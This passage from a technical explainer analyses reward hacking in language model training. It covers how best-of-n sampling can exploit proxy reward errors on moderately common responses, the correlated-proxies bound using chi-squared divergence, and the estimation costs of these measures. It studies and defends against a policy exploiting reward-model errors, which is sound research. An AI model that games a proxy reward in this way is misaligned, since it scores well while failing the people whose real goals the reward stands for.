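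*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), also by Huang and colleagues, shows that this growth with √n sometimes occurs, by constructing cases in which best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least 0.17ε√n. In these cases, the proxy's error is on a response that the base model writes about three times in every n draws. For example, with n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the proxy can overrate a response with a 3% base probability by 0.58 and score all others correctly. That response has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the 100 draws, and best-of-n then keeps it if its inflated score is the highest.

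Best-of-n protects against reward model errors on responses much rarer than one in n, but it can exploit errors on more common ones. Huang and colleagues propose using the extra draws for rejection sampling from a policy with a chi-squared penalty. They prove that this method's reward guarantee does not get worse as the number of draws increases.

### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues used χ² to study when optimizing a proxy is certain to increase the gold reward. They assume only that the two rewards have some positive correlation ρ over the base policy's behavior. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending with less gold reward than the base policy. This is a stricter standard than overoptimization, since a policy can be past its peak gold reward and still be better than the base policy.

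For single responses, we can derive their guarantee from the chi-squared limit. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the base model. The standardized proxy equals ρ times the standardized gold reward plus √(1−ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with gold reward and has a standard deviation of 1. The policy's average error is at most √χ², so

gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1−ρ²) √χ²] / ρ.

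Gold reward must therefore rise if the proxy gain is larger than √(1−ρ²) √χ². This leads to a training penalty whose weight depends on the correlation ρ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the weight as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1−ρ²), so a proxy that correlates better with gold reward needs a weaker penalty.

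A proxy might equal the gold reward on every response except one, which the base model produces with probability one in a billion and the proxy overrates by 10,000. If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, this error adds only 0.1 to the proxy's variance, and the correlation between the two is still 0.95. A policy that gives the overrated response 10% of the time raises the proxy reward by about 950 standard deviations at a KL divergence of only 1.75 nats, so training with any ordinary KL penalty would favor this policy. The chi-squared term is also about 950, which cancels the apparent gain.

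Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulated environments with proxy rewards known to lead to reward hacking. An agent in these environments takes many actions in a row, and a small change in its actions can lead to very different situations. They therefore compared a penalty on changes in the agent's choices in each situation with a penalty on changes in how often it reaches each combination of situation and action. The second kind led to higher true reward in every environment. Among penalties of that kind, χ² often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the penalty's weight. For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, the two kinds are the same if we treat the whole response as a single action, so only the comparison of χ² with KL carries over.

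### What the stricter measures cost

χ² and the maximum density ratio are much harder to estimate than KL for a trained model. Suppose the log density ratio follows a bell curve and the KL is 10 nats. The average density ratio is then exp(20), or about 500 million, but an estimate from 1,000 responses will almost always be far too low, for the same reason that k3 fails at large KL. The maximum density ratio is worse still, because a sample can show only that it is at least as large as the largest ratio found. Best-of-n and threshold sampling avoid this problem, since their construction limits the ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an additional network to approximate the divergences in their experiments.

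The guarantees from χ² also become very loose at the KLs common in reinforcement learning. Any policy at 10 nats has a χ² of at least exp(10) − 1, or about 22,000. The χ² bound on the change in average score is then at least 148 standard deviations, while the KL bound for Gaussian rewards is 4.5. The guarantee for correlated proxies also weakens as KL grows. For a tilted policy with Gaussian rewards, it ensures that gold reward rises at 0.5 nats if the correlation is above 0.65, but at 2 nats the correlation must exceed 0.96. If the two rewards were jointly Gaussian, gold reward would rise for any positive correlation.

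KL adds up over tokens, but density ratios multiply. If each of 200 independent tokens has a χ² of 0.05, the whole response has a χ² of about 17,000. Long responses can therefore have a very large χ² even when no single token's distribution has changed much.

These measures also don't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In the earlier example where training puts a heading on every response, the heading alone raises density ratios by a factor of 7.4. That is about half of a limit of 15, with no change to the content.
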